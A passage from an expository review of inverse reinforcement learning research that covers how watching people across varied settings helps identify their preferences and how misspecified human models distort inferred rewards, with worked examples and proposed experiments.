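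A second setting provides a partial check on these assumptions. In the wheelchair example, two settings yield four choice frequencies, but there are only three differences between rewards to find. The fourth frequency may therefore be inconsistent with the other three, which would show that something other than the door had changed, but not what it was.

Cao and colleagues also prove that watching people who discount future rewards at two different rates can determine the reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which this works in an unchanged environment. However, a researcher can change the environment, for example by jamming a door, more easily than they can change how patient someone is.

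### Choosing which situations to watch

If every new setting takes up the person's time, the robot should watch them in the most informative ones. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how few settings a robot would need if it could make any action lead to any state. They assume that the person always chooses optimally and cares only about which states they are in. The robot first offers choices between pairs of states, and each round of choices halves the number of candidates for the best state. It finds the worst state in the same way. In every other state, it then lets the person either stay or take a gamble between the best and worst states. If they prefer to stay until the chance of the best state exceeds 0.7, their current state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

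The robot can run these tests for many states at once, so the number of settings grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, it would need about 21 settings. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic to control someone's surroundings so completely.

Amin and Singh therefore also studied a robot that can only add or remove walls in a maze. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, which passes through square y, so an observer can't tell whether it also values y. Moving the walls reveals that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, the best square was worth 10, five others were worth 1, and the rest nothing. Even the best of many attempts to infer these rewards from behaviour in a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. Amin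 and Singh's method repeatedly picks the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, and they found it effective.

Unlike the previous study, whose agent never made mistakes, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for noisily rational people, who tend to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. They judge a learned reward function by how well a robot does with it in other settings. The robot first watches the person in each available setting in turn. From then on, it picks the setting where behaviour depends most on the feature weights it is still unsure about. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in the worst available setting then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many settings there are to choose from. In a setting outside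 that list, some loss may remain permanently, because it may depend on preferences that none of the listed settings reveal.

The test used random simulated tasks with 20 states, where the robot could choose from a list of ten settings. In one kind of list, the settings differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the other some were close together and some were far apart. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new settings after 100 demonstrations.

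| Method | Settings differ evenly | Settings differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Picks informative settings from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Tries each setting first, then picks | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Goes through the settings in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learns a reward function in one setting | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copies behaviour from one setting | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Choosing which settings to use helped mainly when they differed unevenly, because some then added little. When they differed evenly, going through them in turn removed most of the loss, so variety mattered more than choice. The last two rows show that copying did better when both methods had seen only one setting, so a learned reward function does not always carry over better than copied behaviour.

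In another test, with 100 mazes, the robot that picked informative mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as a robot that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The first robot often picked mazes in which the person couldn't reach any goal. A noisily rational person in such a maze wanders evenly, which shows that no reachable square is better than the others. Real people might look for an exit or give up, so such mazes would probably be less informative outside a simulation.

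Even with well-chosen settings, errors made in one can carry over to the next. The usual way to use a reward function in a new environment is to estimate it in the old environment and then plan with it in the new one. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) instead solve the equations for both environments together, which makes the result much less sensitive to small errors in the old one. They confirmed this advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

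### Lasting preferences and the goal of the day

At home, a person's goal often changes while the surroundings stay the same. Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, had a robot watch people in several tasks to separate their lasting preferences from the goal of each task. In their example, a robot that notices someone's stiff shoulder during stretching exercises could later fetch utensils from high shelves while that person cooks.

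Their model gives the reward function in task i as

θ + kᵢRᵢ,

where θ holds the weights of the lasting preferences, Rᵢ is the goal of the task and kᵢ is how much the person cares about that goal. The robot knows Rᵢ but has to infer θ and every kᵢ. Suppose a therapist recommends neck stretches on Monday and wrist stretches on Tuesday, and a person does neck stretches on Monday. They may like neck stretches or may be following advice. If they do neck stretches again on Tuesday, a lasting preference becomes the better explanation.

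The model builds on *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Amin, Jiang and Singh, in which a robot does a series of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration whenever it surprises them. Woodworth and colleagues wanted a robot that could learn just by watching, without knowing in advance how much the person cares about each goal.

To find θ and the kᵢ, they extend the margin methods that followed Ng and Russell's work. What the person did in each task must score higher than every alternative, and by more if the alternative is very different. People don't always choose well, so the program may break this rule at a cost, called slack. Among all the solutions, it picks the one that minimises

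|θ|² + B × |k − d|² + C × total slack.

The first term favours weak lasting preferences. The second keeps each kᵢ close to a positive constant d, on the assumption that people usually care about the goal to some extent. The constants B and C weight the second and third terms.

Four people aged 20 to 24 took part in a one-week study. About twice a day, a robot with a screen showed them a physical therapist's advice and let them choose among 16 exercises for ten minutes. The exercises covered eight parts of the body, each with a standing version and a sitting or lying one. The advice varied from day to day, and the researchers encouraged participants to do whatever they liked.

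As the robot saw more sessions, it got better at predicting how long people would exercise in the next one, though each further session helped less. It inferred that one participant preferred to stand and liked exercises for the back. The robot's estimate of θ changed little after the sixth round of calculation, but this shows only that the calculation had converged. Woodworth and colleagues couldn't check whether the estimate was right, because they considered it infeasible to obtain people's true preferences. They also didn't report whether the robot predicted better than a simple guess, such as each person's average so far.

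Varying the goal doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity. Adding a shaping term to θ changes the reward function in every task by that term but leaves behaviour the same. The robot can rule the term out only if its features can't express it, or if the effects of actions change as well. In this study, the room and the exercises were the same all week.

### Evidence from homes and workplaces

To find out whether more situations help with real people, researchers could follow the same people for several months and change the effects of their actions, for example by making a drawer stiffer, slowing down a lift or replacing a tool with a heavier one. Choosing the dates at random would help separate the effects of these changes from gradual shifts in habit. The researchers would wait until people had got used to each change, so that their choices no longer reflected false beliefs about it.

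They could then set aside the data from after the last change and try to predict what each person does in it, first by copying earlier behaviour, then with a reward function learned in a single period, and finally with one learned in all the earlier periods. If the third method was clearly the best for most people, the robot would have learned something lasting about what people want by watching them in more situations. If no single reward function fitted all the periods, either people's preferences or their way of choosing must have changed, and watching them in more situations would not fix that. Todd and Wolpin's field experiment was a test of this kind, but it compared groups rather than following individuals from one setting to the next.

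Good predictions would not prove that the robot had the right reward function, so the researchers should also let it act in the changed setting, using each learned reward function on different days without telling people which. They could count how often people stop or correct the robot, and later ask them which days went best. A warehouse that already records its workers' movements might be an easier place to start than a home, although workers may be following their employer's preferences rather than their own.

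## How much a wrong model of the person distorts the result

Every model of a person is at least slightly wrong, because nobody can specify exactly how people turn preferences into actions. Designers therefore need to know whether a slightly wrong model makes the inferred preferences slightly wrong or completely wrong. Researchers have proved results that seem to support each answer.

### Options the person did not have

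In the cup example, if a lamp that the robot's camera missed blocks the short path, the person's detour is no evidence that they care about the laptop. The robot still raises its estimate of the probability that they do from 0.5 to 0.77. This mistake happens to bring the estimate closer to the truth if the person does care about the laptop, but moves it further away if they care only about speed, in which case every further detour increases the error.

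Freedman and colleagues, who gave the example of the shopper and the peanuts, sorted such errors by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the robot's list of options differed from the person's. They simulated people crossing four grids with patches of lava. Each person picked the best path on their own list, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different list. The table shows the average regret, relative to a robot that used the right list, over 24 cases of each kind. A negative number means the wrong list helped.

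| Was the best path open to the person? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's, and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's, and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's, and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's, and others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often did no harm. The averages in the first three rows are also much smaller than the variation between cases. The last row is different, with a worst-case regret of 24.7.

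The first two rows mirror each other because the person would choose the same path from either list, so swapping the person's list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely, but designers' mistakes are unlikely to balance out this way.

The cup example shows how the error in the last row can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose a chair that the camera missed blocks the detour, so the person can only choose between the short path over the laptop and a slower path over it. People who care about the laptop and people who don't prefer the short path by the same margin, so choosing it doesn't show which kind of person this is. But a robot that assumes the choice was between the short path and the detour lowers its estimated probability that the person cares about the laptop from 0.5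 to 0.14. After three such choices, the estimate falls below 0.01, even if the person does care and took the best path available each time.

Freedman and colleagues advise designers to lean towards a long list of options, which makes this kind of error less likely. This hardly helps in the cup example, where adding the slower path to the robot's list raises the estimate only from 0.14 to 0.17. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. That extra path led to a regret of 0.67. The robot can detect the opposite mistake more easily. If someone does something that isn't on its list, the list must be incomplete, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then switch to a safe default.

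### A limit on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied errors in human models more generally. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

log(true probability of the action ÷ probability according to the model)

over the actions the person really takes. It is zero if the model is exactly right. If a robot used the probabilities of a person who cares only about speed to predict someone who cares about the laptop, the divergence would be 0.83.

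The paper first proves that an arbitrarily small divergence between the robot's model and the person's actual behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. In its example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with a high θ like high numbers, and people with a low θ like low ones. The robot sees someone pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but this person is also attracted to a tiny range of numbers next to 1. If the range is narrow enough, the person will almost never pick a number in it, so the robot's model predicts them almost perfectly but still gives the wrong θ when the robot sees one of these rare picks.

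This construction works by placing the person's quirk exactly where the robot's data are. Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice, and prove a more reassuring result for averages over many possible sets of data:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence.

The number c measures how quickly the model's fit gets worse as the parameters move away from the best ones. With plenty of data, the robot chooses the parameters that fit the behaviour best. At a distance d from these, the average log-probability of the behaviour is lower by at least (c ÷ 2) × d². The true parameters fall short of a perfect fit only by the divergence, so if the divergence is small, they must be close to the robot's choice. Because the distance is squared, halving its guaranteed maximum requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

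The bound can still be very loose. Suppose the robot in the cup example has to infer only the laptop penalty, and knows it is between 0 and 4. Then c is 0.045 and the bound is 44 times the divergence. If the penalty could be as high as 10, the bound is about 16,000 times the divergence. Nearly everyone with a high penalty takes the detour, so their choices reveal little about how high it is.

The bound also requires a single reward function to fit the behaviour best, which is often not the case because of the shaping ambiguity. It further requires strong log-concavity, which means that c is greater than zero for every action and every possible reward. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze that violates this condition, because going up is best when a reward is below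 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also apply the result to particular biases. If the robot assumes the wrong discount γ, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. But for two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and a robot that assumes a discount of 0.90 when the person's is 0.89, their formula only guarantees a divergence below 3.6, which is over four times the divergence between the two kinds of person in the cup example. The formula shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but not that it is small when the model is nearly right.

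In experiments, the errors were much smaller than one might expect from these bounds. On three small grids, the robot had to infer the value of a distant goal from the moves of simulated people, who could also stop at a nearer, less valuable square. Some of them underestimated the risk of slipping, and others put too much weight on the near future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the robot had to infer where simulated pilots wanted to land. The pilots misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. In both environments, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

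Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the robot's model of the person was changed in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation, its inference of where the person wanted to land became more accurate.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The robot had only one number to infer, and it learned from the imitation program rather than directly from the ten people. All the models also lay between a model of a near-perfect pilot and the correct model. An equally small error of another kind might have distorted the inference more.

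### Small errors without a guarantee

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which errors the standard human models are robust to. A robot that assumes people are optimal has no guarantee of correctly inferring what they want if that assumption is wrong in any way. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' results, in which the exact optimal planner failed on noisy demonstrators.

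If people take the best action more often than any other in every state, a robot that assumes noisy rationality will infer a reward function whose best policy is correct, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. This condition holds for many kinds of people, but not for a smoker who wants to quit and usually smokes. The guarantee also covers only the best policy. If the robot has to rank all policies correctly, the only mistake it can safely make is to assume the wrong β.

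A wrong β is harmless only if the robot can rescale the rewards to compensate. Suppose the robot fixes the penalty for each unit of extra time at 1 and sees the person take the detour 88% of the time. With the correct β of 1, it infers a laptop penalty of 3, but with a β of 0.5 it infers 5. It would then take a detour of 4 extra time units, which the person would not want. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also fixed the size of the weights, and assuming the wrong skill level led to worse results in their simulations too.

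Under any of the standard models, an error in the discount or in the transition probabilities can make the inferred reward rank policies incorrectly. Even a nearly correct discount doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking, as Skalse and Abate showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). In 2023 they had presumed that the ranking would be nearly correct in that case. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated ones.

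By this measure, any error in the discount or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward 0.5 or more away from the true one. If a human model is continuous, meaning small changes in the reward lead to small changes in behaviour, a tiny error in predicting behaviour can lead the robot to infer the opposite ranking. The noisily rational model is continuous, as are most alternatives designers might use.

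A robot can misjudge what a person wants if it has the wrong transition probabilities, which describe how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. For example, someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot expects a push to the right to move the arm straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for each of these movements. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the robot can't tell which is correct from how often the person pushes right. If the arm in fact always goes straight, the person is rewarded under the first function and penalised under the second. The mistake about the arm is large in this example, which is adapted from Skalse and Abate, but a smaller mistake can have the same effect if the rewards are larger.

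### How both results can be true

The two groups measure errors in the reward differently. Suppose the detour is worth 0.01 more than the short path to one person and 0.01 less to another. With β = 1, the first person takes the detour on 50.25% of trips and the second on 49.75%, so a model that is wrong by half a percentage point could lead the robot to confuse them. This is the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's measure, because the two people rank the paths in opposite orders. It is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure, because the two laptop penalties are 1.01 and 0.99. Hong and colleagues' measure seems more relevant to someone who wants a cup of coffee carried, since the wrong path is only 0.01 worse for them.

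If the paths always differed in value by at least 1, people would take the detour on at least 73% of trips or at most 27%, and the same half-point error could not reverse the robot's conclusion. But as Skalse and Abate point out, requiring large numbers in the reward function isn't enough. Shaping can make the numbers arbitrarily large without making the preference any stronger.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate object to the more optimistic result on three grounds. The distance between two reward functions' parameters can be small even when the functions rank policies in opposite orders, and large when they rank them identically. A unique best-fitting reward function is rare in practice. They also call strong log-concavity a "rather opaque condition", because Hong and colleagues do not establish when to expect it.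 These are fair criticisms of the bound as a guarantee, but they don't show that large errors are common.

The proof about the discount relies on large rewards that nearly cancel. Suppose the robot assumes a discount of 0.90, but the person's is 0.89. The robot could add 90 to the reward for stopping at the kitchen counter and subtract 100 at the next step. These changes cancel exactly at 0.90, so the robot can't rule them out. At 0.89 the later loss is worth only 89, so stopping seems 1 better than it is. Adding 9,000 and subtracting 10,000 would make it seem 100 better. But if the robot considered only changes of up to 1, the distortion could be at most 0.01.

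Most practical methods limit the possible rewards, for example with a prior that favours small weights. Skalse and Abate say that such limits might avoid some of their negative results, but must not exclude the true reward. Designers face the same trade-off when they choose a list of features.

The wrong discount can also be harmless if the robot plans with it in the same surroundings. A noisily rational person's most frequent action in each state is their best one. The inferred reward, combined with the discount of 0.90, reproduces those frequencies and so makes the same action best. The error matters when the robot uses the reward with another discount or in a new place, and such reuse is a main reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour. The two groups largely agree on this. Hong and colleagues chose not to bound the robot's later performance because some new environment can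 always magnify a small error in the reward.

The other difference is between worst and typical cases. Skalse and Abate's guarantee fails if there is a single pair of reward functions that the robot might confuse, even if nobody has either of them. They suggest asking how likely a large error is for reward functions that people plausibly have, and explain how their framework could be used to calculate this, but they don't estimate it for real people.

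A 2026 result by Villin and colleagues gives some support to the optimistic view. They assume that in every setting, the person behaves exactly as a noisily rational person with slightly different weights would. A wrong β is an error of this kind as long as the rescaled weights stay within the robot's limits. Under this assumption, the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch reduces the loss to a quarter. But the assumption excludes people whose mistakes look like one preference in one kitchen and another in the next.

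### The right kind of mistake

The experiments by Hong and colleagues started from a correct model and made it gradually worse. Chan and colleagues instead looked at what happens when a robot uses the wrong kind of model altogether. In their driving simulation, the robot had to decide which of four reward functions a driver had. When it knew how far ahead the driver planned, it gave the right one an average probability of 50% for drivers who planned three steps ahead, and 44% for those who planned five. For drivers who planned seven steps ahead the figure was 25%, no better than guessing, because they drove in much the same way whatever they wanted. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported losses.)

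A robot that wrongly assumes short-sighted drivers are noisily rational loses the benefit of their more revealing behaviour. In both the researchers' random decision problems and the driving simulation, the harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality under the right model.

In one grid example, a person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because they don't notice a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational infers that they value the near reward almost as much as the distant one, since otherwise they would have gone to the distant one. Watching the same person again would make the robot more confident in this mistaken inference.

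In many cases, however, the robot did better than with noisy rationality as long as its model of the person had the right kind of bias, even if the strength was wrong. Assuming short-sightedness also helped when the robot had its form wrong. For example, the robot could assume that people discount the future steeply when they actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. This helps designers, who are more likely to know that people are short-sighted than exactly how short-sighted they are.

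More data can correct some errors in the model but not others. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates someone who repeatedly chooses between four options while learning how good each one is. If an observer was wrong about how uncertain this person was at the start, the observer's errors were largest early on and generally shrank with more observations. If the observer used the wrong formula for how the person turns estimates into choices, an error remained even when the observer knew the exact choice probabilities. For a robot that stays with its owner for years, being wrong about the owner's initial uncertainty may therefore be less serious than being wrong about how the owner chooses.

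A robot may get no warning that its model of the person is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that a wrong model still produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own.

### What tests with people show so far

Schwarzer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reward inference can be "highly brittle" when the model of the person is wrong. They cite Hong and colleagues in support, although most of that paper's results are reassuring. Direct evidence from real people is scarce, because recent studies have mostly varied how robots ask questions rather than how they interpret the answers.

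The closest thing to a direct test is a study by Merker and colleagues in which people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The same demonstrations helped or hurt depending on the robot's assumption about what people were paying attention to, but the effect was small.

Knox and colleagues' delivery game allows a similar comparison, and the less accurate of its two human models was good enough once there was enough data. These results fit the optimistic view better than the pessimistic one, but the robots were tested on much the same tasks they had learned from.

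*MILE* (2025) tests a human model more directly, by predicting when people will step in to correct a real robot. People stepped in about 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted these interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. But the inferred preferences can be badly wrong even when the predictions are accurate, as Shah and colleagues found with their grids.

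A better test compares the inferred reward with one the researchers already know. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared robot movements on a tabletop and in a navigation task. The instructions they received defined the true reward, so the researchers could measure how closely the inferred one matched it. For example, participants learned that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy. Merker and colleagues tested their questions in a similar way, showing participants three movements chosen using the true reward before asking for comparisons.

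To find out which theoretical result better describes practice, researchers could pay people to steer a robot arm, with a bonus that depended on time, spills and distance from a laptop. They would use some rounds only to measure how each person turns a known bonus into movements. From these rounds, they could build an accurate model of that person, then make many slightly wrong versions of it. Some would have the wrong β or discount, some the wrong assumption about how the arm responds, and some the wrong list of options. All would diverge from the person's actual behaviour by about the same small amount.

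The robot would use each version to infer the bonus from other rounds, then do the task itself, first with the same arm and table and then with a heavier arm or a different layout. The researchers would calculate how much of the bonus it lost. If the loss stayed small for every kind of error and shrank as the models improved, Hong and colleagues' result would be the better guide to practice. If some errors caused large losses despite being no bigger than the others, Skalse and Abate's warnings would apply to real people, and designers would know which assumptions to check most carefully.

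It would also help to find, for each version, the most damaging reward function that fits the person's movements about as well as the one the robot chose. If the robot did badly only with these alternatives, the missing guarantee would be less of a concern for robots whose priors make such rewards unlikely. The bonus would have to be large enough to outweigh people's own wishes, such as getting the task over with. Otherwise, the researchers wouldn't know the true reward either.
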